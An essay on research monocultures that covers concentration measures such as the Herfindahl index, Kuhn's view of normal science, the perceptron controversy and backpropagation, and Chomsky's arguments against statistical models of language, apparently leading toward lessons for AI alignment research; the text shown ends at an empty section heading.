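# Research monocultures: what happened when one framing dominated a field, and what it suggests for AI alignment

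## What a research monoculture is and how to judge the charge

A research monoculture is a field in which work within one framing gets most of the funding, posts and prestige, so few people pursue rival framings. A framing is a shared view of what the problem is, which questions count and what a solution would look like. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where growing a single crop can be very productive but reduces biodiversity. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, applied it to AI research because deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, had grown to the detriment of other approaches. Critics have made similar charges about string theory in theoretical physics and about the claim, in Alzheimer's research, that a protein fragment called amyloid-beta starts the disease.

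The question also arises for AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, or ought to intend, for them. Researchers have to divide a large and unclear problem into parts, such as choosing a good goal and getting a model to adopt it, and how they divide it influences what people study and fund. If most of the field relies on one mistaken division, researchers may not discover the mistake until powerful systems are in use.

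### Four things that can be concentrated

People who complain of a monoculture may mean any of four things. One is who gets doctoral places, jobs and promotion. Another is who gets money. FEBS Network's *Monopolies and monocultures* compares research funding to a consumer market, in which large and well-funded institutes can end up with most of the money. But this is concentration across institutions, and a few rich institutes could in principle support a dozen framings among them.

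Methods can also converge while jobs and money stay spread out. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) takes up Messeri and Crockett's (2024) distinction between "monocultures of knowers", where scientists share a standpoint, and "monocultures of knowing", where they all do science the same way. Messeri and Crockett warned of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are searching the whole range of possible answers when their common tools have already narrowed it.

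The last of the four is the standard a field uses to judge work. Koch and Peterson stress it for AI, where predictive accuracy on fixed test data came to outweigh virtues such as explainability. A single standard can entrench a framing more than extra funding can, because a rival with a different aim will look like a failure even when it achieves that aim.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the leading framing's share of posts or grant money. It is easy to understand, but it leaves out how the rest of the field divides. A framing with half the posts has the same share whether a single strong rival holds the other half or fifty small groups split it.

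Economists use the Herfindahl index (also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index) to capture this. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the share of one framing, s₂ the share of another, and so on. Squaring gives large shares more weight. The index also has a plain meaning: if someone draws two researchers at random (allowing the same person to come up twice), H is the chance that both work within the same framing. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of framings. It gives the number of equally sized framings that would produce the same index.

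In a field with one framing at 50% and five at 10% each, the large framing contributes 0.5² = 0.25 and the small ones contribute 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, so H is 0.30. The effective number of framings is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. The field has six framings but is as concentrated as one with slightly more than three framings of equal size.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* describes the version that American competition authorities use, which expresses shares in percentage points and has a maximum of 10,000. A market of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent scores 2,600. The authorities generally treat 1,000 to 1,800 as moderate concentration and anything above 1,800 as high. The example field would score 3,000. But these thresholds are for screening company mergers for market power, and they do not carry over to science, where nobody has shown at what level concentration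 begins to slow discovery.

There is also more than one way to compute an effective number. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, works with a version based on entropy, e raised to the power −Σ s ln s, which gives small groups more weight than the inverse Herfindahl index does. The two can differ a great deal:

| Field | Largest share | Herfindahl index | Effective number (1/H) | Effective number (entropy) |
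|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two framings at 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One at 50%, five at 10% | 50% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| One at 50%, fifty at 1% | 50% | 0.26 | 3.9 | 14.1 |

The largest share is the same in all three rows. The field in the last row has about four framings or fourteen, depending on how much a group with 1% of the posts should count. How much it should count depends on whether so small a group can sustain a research programme.

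These numbers all ignore how much the framings differ. Van Dam divides diversity into three components: variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly members are spread across them) and disparity (how much the types differ). Ordinary effective numbers cover variety and balance but treat every type as wholly distinct. Van Dam gives the example of three equally large industries that each employ three occupations. If no occupations overlap, a measure that includes disparity gives 3. It falls to 2.08 if all three industries share one occupation, and to 1.89 if each pair shares a different one, while the ordinary effective number stays at 3. Likewise, five nominal rivals that accept the dominant framing's main assumption add much less diversity than five wholly distinct framings would.

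A framing's share of a field also depends on the denominator. When the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed string theory's critics in *The theory crisis in physics compared to the replication crisis*, a physicist replied that string theory is a small fraction of high-energy theory, and that high-energy physics is a minority of physics. A framing that holds half the positions in a specialty holds only 5% of the discipline if the specialty is a tenth of it. Both figures are correct, so critics and defenders can each choose the one that suits them. The sensible denominator is the number of people working on the problem the framing claims to solve. Even that can mislead, because the worry Gelman describes is about where the most brilliant students go, and counting positions gives every student equal weight.

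### Four claims inside one complaint

Critics usually argue, roughly as Musser (2026) does in *Risky Business*, that progress suffers because funding agencies and scientists favour tried-and-tested avenues over new ideas. Musser reports that when Brandon Ogbunu visited graduate schools in 2003, a prospective adviser gave him a ten-year plan for success: pick a virus family, work on it, pick a related one, then apply for the grant that starts a laboratory.

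Stories like this are persuasive, but the complaint they support combines four claims: the field was concentrated, the evidence did not justify the concentration, rivals were held back and did not lose on merit alone, and they would have done better with more support. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a critic can be right about some and wrong about the rest.

Concentration is the easiest to establish, given a stated denominator and a measure like those above.

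Whether the evidence justified a framing's dominance depends on what people knew at the time. A framing's later failure does not show that its supporters were foolish to back it, because a reasonable bet can lose. The same results might also justify giving a framing 60% of a field's effort but not 95%. Agreement within the field is a poor guide to whether the dominance was justified. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as researchers come to share assumptions, methods and data sets, their findings replicate more often, but that this success may depend on those narrow shared conditions. The paper calls this the opposite of robust detection, which requires different methods to reach the same answer. Better evidence would come from independent methods, or from trials and working systems whose results could have contradicted the framing.

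The claim that rivals were held back often turns into a hunt for prejudice, and prejudice is not necessary. The philosophers of science Remco Heesen and Jan-Willem Romeijn, in a passage that *The Matthew Effect, Mono-cultures, and the Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2025) quotes, argue that editors who purge every unconscious bias still face "a purely statistical Matthew effect". (The Matthew effect is the tendency of those who already have an advantage to gain more.)

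An invented example shows how a fair editor can still put a rival framing at a disadvantage. Suppose that papers from two framings have the same average true quality, set at zero, with a standard deviation of one. The editor knows the leading framing well, so the estimates for its papers follow their true quality closely and have a standard deviation of 0.9. The editor has less to go on for the unfamiliar framing and sensibly keeps those estimates nearer the average, so their standard deviation is only 0.6. If the journal takes papers with an estimated quality of 1.2 or more, it accepts about 9% of the familiar papers and about 2% of the unfamiliar ones. Funding can widen the gap, since grants lead to successes that attract further grants, and so can senior staff whose own interests shape recruitment. Fair treatment therefore does not prove that a rival lost on merit. Nor is a low acceptance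 rate proof of mistreatment, since some programmes attract few people because they do not work.

The claim that the rivals would have done better is the hardest to establish, because it is a counterfactual. A rival's later success is some evidence for it, but that success may have depended on instruments, data or computing power that did not exist earlier, in which case more support would have made little difference.

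Simulations can show what might determine whether convergence helps or hurts a field. Fazelpour and colleagues modelled a research strategy as a string of yes-or-no choices, where the value of one choice may depend on several others. Simulated researchers improved their strategies by changing a choice within their own expertise, copying a more successful neighbour, or asking an AI system. When the system gave everyone the same advice, the community gained only if the problem split into nearly independent parts and researchers relied on the advice moderately. Otherwise they converged too early and did worse in the long run. More frequent copying among researchers also brought faster gains at first and less exploration later. The model concerns AI advice rather than dominant framings, so it applies to the historical cases only by analogy. Still, the same behaviour helped on one kind of problem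 and hurt on another, which makes a blanket verdict on convergence hard to defend.

### Kuhn's defence of consolidation

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that a mature science advances by narrowing its focus. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) uses "paradigm" for a concrete achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from competing schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to solve. It calls the research that builds on a paradigm "normal science". A paradigm is more than a framing, which can come to dominate on promise or prestige, because it begins with something that worked, if only on a few problems.

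Kuhn's example, in *The Route to Normal Science*, is the study of electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. In such a period each writer has to rebuild the field from its foundations, and writes as much to answer other schools as to explain nature. Then Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and most electricians came to accept the theory behind his explanation. The theory was incomplete, since it could not fully explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." With a shared theory, electricians stopped going over fundamentals, built specialised equipment, and studied selected effects far more closely than before.

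Kuhn grants that normal science has "drastically restricted vision" but calls the restrictions essential, because they force scientists to study some part of nature "in a detail and depth that would otherwise be unimaginable". He also says that normal science has a built-in mechanism that loosens the restrictions once the paradigm stops working.

That mechanism is the anomaly, a result that violates expectation. Scientists need precise expectations to notice one, and the paradigm supplies them. As Kuhn writes in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, "Anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm." Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895 because a screen glowed unexpectedly during a routine study of cathode rays. Kuhn thinks even resistance to new ideas is useful, because it keeps scientists from dropping a good theory over every stray result and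 ensures that the anomalies that do overturn it reach the core of existing knowledge.

Kuhn acknowledged the drawbacks of a single dominant framing. Those who cling to older views are "simply read out of the profession", which then ignores their work, and researchers often do not see phenomena that do not fit. Chemists who bombarded uranium in the 1930s expected to produce heavy elements, so they tested mainly for those. They studied the reaction for almost five years before recognising that the atom had split. Kuhn also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people playing cards, including oddities such as a red six of spades. Most people at first named the odd cards as normal ones, without hesitation. Even when people saw the cards for forty times as long as they needed to recognise ordinary ones, more than a tenth of the odd cards were not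 identified correctly.

Kuhn's defence of narrowness therefore holds best where experiments give frequent, clear results. Electricians could see within days whether a device worked. Where experiments are impossible or take decades, or where researchers can adjust the theory to fit any result, a field can stay narrow and lose the mechanism that was supposed to end its narrowness.

### Why the famous cases mislead

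Most of the evidence on monocultures comes from case histories, which people write because something appears to have gone wrong. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that reviewers initially rejected many now-famous papers for challenging established dogma. Reviewers also rejected many papers that deserved it, but few people collect those cases. The same paper reports that there is no consensus on how large the risks of monoculture in science are.

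A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that 100 fields consolidate and 10 of them suffer for it. If eight of those 10 become well-known cautionary tales, and only two of the other 90 become well known as consolidations, then 80% of the famous cases are failures, even though only 10% of all the consolidations failed. People usually call a successful consolidation settled science rather than a "monoculture".

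Famous cases could also lead us to underestimate the harm. If a dominant framing pushed out a good rival before anyone developed it, no later success would reveal the loss, and the case would never become famous. We can therefore learn from notorious failures how consolidation does harm, but not how often. To estimate how often, researchers also need to examine consolidations that worked well, and to choose which fields to study without knowing the outcomes.

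## Symbolic AI and the abandonment of neural networks, 1956 to 1986

Artificial intelligence is one of the few fields in which a rival to the dominant approach lost nearly all its support and later recovered, so we can compare what people thought of the rival when it had little support with what it eventually did. In the 1950s researchers had two main ideas for building an intelligent machine. Symbolic AI uses explicit symbols and rules written by people, while a neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from examples. By the late 1960s symbolic AI had most of the American funding, and most of the leading network groups had moved to other work. Networks stayed out of favour until about 1986.

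### Two ways to build an intelligent machine

Symbolic AI took shape around a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation supported with $7,500. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went there to report on their work, which had just produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. Such programs store each formula as a structure of symbols and use rules of thumb to search for the next step.

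Newell and Simon later turned the approach into a general hypothesis, writing in 1976 that a system that manipulates symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" is the bolder half of that claim, because it implies that anything intelligent, including a brain, is a symbol system. Someone who accepts it has little reason to fund a rival approach. The framing also led researchers to postpone work on learning, the main thing neural networks had to offer. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote in 1968 that the field had "agreed to set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge" until it better understood how to represent and use knowledge.

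The best-known network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the Office of Naval Research. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) traces its history through published papers and interviews with the people involved. At a press event in July 1958, Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer. It classified squares as being on the left or right side of a field and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence."

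Rosenblatt's team then built the Mark 1, which had a "retina" of 400 input points, 512 association units that each received signals from at most 40 of those points, and 8 output units. The connections from the retina to the association units were fixed. Learning changed only those from the association units to the outputs, which is why people now call it a single-layer network.

An output unit multiplies each incoming signal x by the strength, or weight, w of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold θ:

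output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise

The learning rule changes nothing after a right answer. If the unit fires when it should not, the rule lowers the weights on the inputs that were on and raises the threshold. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the rule does the reverse.

Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire only when both are on, a function called AND. Both weights start at 1, the threshold starts at 0.5, and each correction has a size of 0.5. For the input (1, 0), the sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, which exceeds the threshold, so the unit fires when it should not. The rule lowers the first weight to 0.5, leaves the second at 1 because its input was off, and raises the threshold to 1. After this single correction, the unit handles all four cases correctly. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0, 0.5 and 1, none of which exceeds the threshold, and (1,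 1) gives 1.5, which does.

Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights and threshold classifies every example correctly, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This result is called the perceptron convergence theorem. If the weights start at zero and the threshold counts as one more weight, the rule makes at most (R/γ)² corrections, where R is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the distance from the best dividing boundary to the nearest example. The number of corrections can be very large when the two classes lie close together. The theorem does not apply if no setting classifies every example correctly.

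Rosenblatt knew that many tasks had no correct setting. The perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could not recognise a square in one corner as the same shape as a square in another. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including how to train a network with more than one adjustable layer and how to separate a figure from its background.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

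Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert began a joint study of the perceptron's limits in about 1963 and published it as *Perceptrons* in 1969. People usually illustrate its results with a function called exclusive-or, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit that computed XOR would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Input (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Input (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
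- Input (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Input (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all the conditions.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, now called a hidden unit, solves the problem. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output, each with a weight of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. The input (1, 1) then gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give 1 and turn it on. This was already known in 1969. J. K. Hawkins had used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, which described additional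 layers as the most attractive remedy.

The book's deeper results concerned perceptrons with association units. Minsky and Papert allowed each association unit to compute any function of a limited number of retina points. They then asked how large that number had to be for a given task. To compute parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd or even, at least one unit had to take input from the whole retina.

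The proof relies on the fact that parity depends only on how many points are on, not on which ones. If some perceptron computes parity, we can average its weighted sum over every rearrangement of the points, and the average will still fall on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on the number of active points, m. If no association unit is connected to more than k points, it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. But as m goes from 0 to n, the right answer alternates between even and odd, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n. On the Mark 1's retina, some unit would have needed connections to all 400 points, ten times as many as any of its units could have. A unit like that could compute parity alone, which defeats the purpose of combining many units that each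 respond to a few points.

Minsky and Papert found a similar obstacle in deciding whether a figure is one connected piece. Their example was a long figure whose two ends are too far apart for any one association unit to cover both. The figure is disconnected at first, changing either end connects it, and changing both disconnects it again. Each change alone must raise the weighted sum above the threshold, so both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as for XOR. The book added that ordinary computer programs could do both tasks easily.

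David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too, and asked whether anyone could see if the number of dots in a newspaper photograph was odd or even. This was a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weaker defence of it as a useful machine.

Block's other, more important objection was that network researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with several layers, and the book had no theorem ruling those out. It offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile," and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Researchers knew that a hidden layer let networks compute functions like XOR, but nobody had an efficient and dependable way to train one.

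### Who left, and why

That training problem had led most of the leading American network groups to give up before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a good learning rule for one layer and spent years looking for a rule that worked on two. Widrow told Olazaran that they tried again and again but never succeeded. In about 1965 the group turned to adaptive antennas and filters, where the single-layer rule worked very well. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

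At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen's group hit the same problem as its money ran out. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, recalled thinking they had "reached pretty much as far as we could go." By 1966 they had hired one of Minsky's students to teach them the main programming language of symbolic AI, and they later built Shakey, a mobile robot that reasoned with symbols. Rosenblatt stayed with perceptrons, working on a machine that was meant to see, hear and speak, and died in a boating accident in 1971.

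### The Navy's money and ARPA's

Funding made it easier to leave neural networks. From 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) had an office for computing research that turned AI from a set of small projects into a large field. In a study quoted by Olazaran, James Fleck put ARPA's share of American AI funding at about 75% for the ten years from 1964. The money went mainly to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and later SRI. The National Research Council reports that Project MAC, a computing programme at MIT, gave AI about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or some $770,000 a year.

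Rosenblatt's money came from the Navy. Marvin Denicoff, who managed AI funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that in the 1960s the office had funds at the level of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. If Denicoff meant a typical project, MIT's AI work received at least fifteen times as much. The gap may have been smaller for Rosenblatt. A Cornell colleague said at a 1971 memorial that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" in grants, for research that by then also included memory experiments on rats, but that most of this money disappeared within a few years. Denicoff, however, said that the Navy never gave Rosenblatt the kind of money the work required.

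Denicoff thought Rosenblatt failed to attract funding on ARPA's scale because the perceptron had no prospect of a large practical benefit, and was sure this happened well before *Perceptrons* appeared. But Denicoff also called the idea that more money would have meant more progress "too easy an answer". In Denicoff's experience, a funding programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years, and someone always says they needed only one more year and another million dollars.

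Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons* partly because of competition for these funds. Minsky told Olazaran that network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" even though work on the existing ones was making no progress.

### Did the book or the institutions settle it?

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes an "official history" in which Minsky and Papert's proofs showed that the whole network approach had to be abandoned. Olazaran argues that people came to read Minsky and Papert's book this way because symbolic AI had become an established institution, with its own authorities and its own system for allocating resources. The theorems alone did not require that reading. Once symbolic AI had the funding, computers and students, a critic of perceptrons could point to a working alternative, while defenders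 of networks could only promise future results.

The interviews in the 1991 thesis support part of this. They show that the book did not cause the exodus, since Widrow's group and SRI had already left, and that its arguments carried little weight with people working on more complicated networks. Widrow thought the proofs were good mathematics and "pretty much irrelevant." The interviews also show how close the two camps were. Minsky had been a consultant to SRI, and Rosen remembered that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business."

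Olazaran's interviews give less support to the idea that institutional strength decided the outcome. The former network researchers mostly described a technical problem that they could not solve. Olazaran's method also makes it hard to weigh that problem fairly. It assumes that one side's technical superiority is a result of how a controversy ends and so cannot explain the ending, which rules out the conclusion that networks lost because they were stuck. The interviews also date from 1989, when networks were back in fashion and everyone involved had a reason to revise the story. Olazaran does establish that people went from theorems about single-layer networks to a verdict on all networks without proof, and that the success of symbolic AI made this step seem natural.

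Papert, a critic of neural networks, gives a similar account in *One AI or Many?* (1988). He admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought misleading applications of networks were wasting money and effort. But he says *Perceptrons* demonstrated "something much less" than the death of the approach, and that over half of the book described things perceptrons could do. He blames a culture in AI that wanted one universal mechanism for intelligence, where an exact account of a machine's abilities and limits looks like a verdict against it. This is plausible, though it leaves out the book's prediction that further layers would be sterile, and Minsky's later remark to a journalist that the book had "put a stop" to papers on perceptrons.

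### Backpropagation and the revival

A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Stephen Grossberg worked on them in the United States, and later complained of "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert at MIT. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan ran their own programmes without ARPA funding.

The missing training method turned out to be backpropagation, which depends mainly on a change to the units. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A small change in any weight, even one deep inside the network, then changes the final error slightly, and calculus gives the size and direction of the effect.

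Take a hidden unit with output h that feeds an output unit through a weight v. The output unit produces y when the target is t. With the usual S-shaped curve, the correction signal for the output unit is

d = (t − y) × y(1 − y)

where y(1 − y) is the slope of the curve at that point. The hidden unit has no target of its own, so the method passes the signal back through the connection:

d_h = d × v × h(1 − h)

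Each weight into the hidden unit then changes by d_h times the input on that connection, times a small step size. Suppose y is 0.6, t is 1, h is 0.5 and v is −2. Then d = 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096 and d_h = 0.096 × (−2) × 0.25 = −0.048. With a step size of 0.5, a weight from an active input falls by 0.024. The weight should fall because the output was too low and this hidden unit was reducing it. In a network with more layers, the same step repeats backwards, one layer at a time.

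Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it attracted little attention. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. That same year, Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which revived connectionism. In one of the book's demonstrations, a network learned XOR after 2,232 repetitions of the training cycle.

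Papert remarked that a believer could see this network as proof that connectionism was alive, and a sceptic could see that it was barely alive. His more serious criticism was that all the new results concerned toy problems, and that nothing showed the method would still work at a realistic size. That was a fair description of the evidence in 1988, but the method later worked in networks many orders of magnitude larger.

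Backpropagation had no convergence theorem like Rosenblatt's. It can settle on weights that are better than similar ones but may not be the best overall. In 1962 Widrow had described a procedure for two adjustable layers that had been "found to work well" in experiments on small networks, but it lacked the guarantee of his single-layer rule, and his group eventually dropped the problem. By 1986 researchers were ready to accept a method because it worked in practice.

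Funders quickly changed their minds about neural networks. According to *Military Funding*, a short account of the episode, DARPA proposed an eight-year, $390 million programme of neural network research in 1988, and one of the agency's office directors announced that "the future of machine intelligence is not AI." The director meant symbolic AI, which DARPA had funded since the 1960s.

### Could the computers of the time have run useful networks?

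If the hardware was too weak, neglecting neural networks did little harm. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period," before chips with very large numbers of components, and that a large perceptron would have been pointless even if someone had paid for it.

Papert disagreed. He argued that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease." Rough arithmetic supports this for the XOR network. If each of the 2,232 repetitions takes 100 operations, the whole run takes about 223,000 operations, or 22 seconds on a machine doing 10,000 a second. Papert's opinion carries extra weight because it is awkward for a critic of networks. If the demonstrations were possible in 1970, the field could have learned much earlier that hidden layers were trainable.

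The two men were talking about different things, and both were probably right. Researchers could have used the computers of 1970 to show that the "sterile" judgement was mistaken, but those machines could not have run anything like the networks that later made the approach useful.

### How the case stands against the four claims

There is good evidence that the field was concentrated. Fleck's 75% is one funder's share, not one framing's, but other evidence also suggests concentration. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited the main early collection of AI papers in 1963 and left out neural networks on the grounds that their progress was "barely discernible." Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* notes that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were AI researchers who favoured the symbolic approach. This evidence can't be used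 to calculate a Herfindahl index because none of it counts researchers by framing.

The evidence for concentrating on symbolic AI was weaker by the mid-1970s than it had been in 1965. At that earlier point symbolic programs were proving theorems and solving puzzles, while networks did well on simple problems and badly on harder ones. A funder had good reasons to prefer symbolic AI, but not to neglect networks almost entirely, because the case against layered networks was a hunch. Simon had predicted in 1960 that machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. By the mid-1970s researchers had found that many of their central problems became intractable as they grew. Even so, membership of the main American AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, with networks still out of favour. Poor results did not weaken the field's commitment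 to symbolic AI in the way Kuhn's account of anomalies would suggest.

Rivals did face obstacles that had nothing to do with merit. According to Communications of the ACM, ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review, and the first head of its computing office came from MIT's circle and later returned to MIT. Computers were scarce outside the favoured laboratories, and SRI's neural network group had none for simulations until 1964. Even after the group gave up networks, Rosen needed a year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to fund the robot project, partly because some people at ARPA disliked perceptrons. But these obstacles added to a real technical failure, and it is hard to say how many people would have stayed if the obstacles had not existed.

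How much sooner neural networks would have advanced with more support is the most uncertain part of this history. More money might not have produced backpropagation in the 1960s, because capable groups had worked on the problem for years and failed. The later delay is harder to excuse. Werbos's 1974 thesis contained a method that answered the field's best-known objection to networks, but few network researchers were left to notice it, and the revival took another twelve years. With a modest community still at work, it could plausibly have come several years earlier. The gain for useful systems would probably have been smaller, since networks went through another lull after the 1980s and became dominant in AI only after 2012, with far more data and computing power.

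## Generative linguistics and statistical models of language since 1957

Statistical models of language fell out of favour among linguists in the 1960s, much as neural networks did in AI, but engineers working on speech transcription and machine translation took them up. These engineers had different funders and a different test of success. Large language models, which descend from their systems, can now hold long and fluent conversations. Linguists disagree about whether this counts against generative theory, which had displaced statistical models in their field.

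### What Chomsky set out to explain

Noam Chomsky of MIT proposed in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) that linguists should write generative grammars. A generative grammar is an explicit set of rules that produces all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. In this approach, linguists study the knowledge that lets speakers recognise a sentence as grammatical even if they have never heard it. Recorded speech and text are only evidence about that knowledge.

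English questions show why Chomsky thought this knowledge had to be structured. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, and finding that verb requires grouping the words into phrases within phrases. Hunter (2024) explains in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that no rule based on counting works. The word that moves is third in "The dog will bark" but sixth in "The dog in the corner will bark". Moving the first "will" fails for "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", and moving the last one fails for "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark". Rules that depend on phrases are found throughout human languages, and no known language has a rule that can only be stated by counting words.

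Children learn such rules from fairly little speech. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, put a child's input at no more than about ten million words a year. Most three-year-olds know fewer than a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of the language they hear. Chomsky concluded that children are born with constraints on what a language can be, which he called universal grammar. This inference is called the poverty of the stimulus argument.

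### "Colorless green ideas" and unseen events

Chomsky's case against statistics rested on the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. The first is grammatical but meaningless, and the second is neither grammatical nor meaningful. Chomsky assumed that no part of either had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English. He concluded that probability could not distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

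Chomsky's argument holds for a bigram model that relies on raw counts. Such a model estimates the probability of each word from the word before it. Suppose it is trained only on "green leaves fall", "new ideas spread" and "old dogs sleep". None of the word pairs in "green ideas sleep" or "sleep ideas green" appears in those sentences, so the model gives both strings a probability of zero, as he expected.

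The usual remedy is smoothing, which reserves some probability for events that have not occurred yet. The crudest method adds one to every count. The corpus has nine different words, and "green" precedes another word once, so the counts after "green" now add up to ten and "ideas" has a probability of 1/10. This removes the zeros but doesn't solve the problem, because the scrambled string gets a slightly higher probability than the grammatical one.

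The model also needs to generalise from words to kinds of words. It can do so by first predicting the class of the next word and then the word itself:

p(next word | previous word) = Σ p(class | previous word) × p(next word | class)

Suppose the classes are adjectives, nouns and verbs, each with three equally common words. "Green" has been followed once, by a noun. Adding one to each class's count gives a noun a probability of 2/4 after "green". "Ideas" is one of three nouns, so "green ideas" gets 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The same calculation gives "ideas sleep" 1/6. The scrambled string contains "sleep ideas" and "ideas green" instead. Nothing has followed "sleep", so each class gets 1/3 and "sleep ideas" gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. An adjective has never followed "ideas", so "ideas green" gets 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.

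| Model | "green ideas sleep" | "sleep ideas green" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 0 | 0 |
| Add one to every word pair | 1/100 | 1/90 |
| Add one, with word classes | 1/36 | 1/108 |

(The table leaves out the probability of the first word, which is the same for both strings.) With classes, the grammatical string is three times as probable as the scrambled one, although every word pair in it is new.

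In *Formal grammar and information theory*, Pereira (2000) ran this kind of test on Chomsky's own strings. The model learned 16 classes from newspaper text without grammatical labels, and it made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order. Classes also make such a model much easier to learn, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while a 16-class model needs about 320,000. Pereira points out that one of the earliest smoothing methods, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, appeared in print in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

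Defenders of generative grammar now accept that Chomsky's argument fails. Sprouse and colleagues report in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018) that even a model based on three-word sequences favours the original string by a factor of about 38. But they found that the probabilistic models they examined missed phenomena that existing theories of syntax capture. Probability depends on topic, length and word rarity as well as grammar, so a long grammatical sentence about an obscure subject can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Pereira therefore refuted Chomsky's argument without showing that grammaticality and probability are the same thing.

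Pereira made another point that matters more for the later debate. Everyone agrees that a learner needs some constraints to generalise from limited data. Those who argue from the poverty of the stimulus also claim that these constraints must be specific to language, but nothing in the mathematics of learning requires that.

### How dominant was generative grammar?

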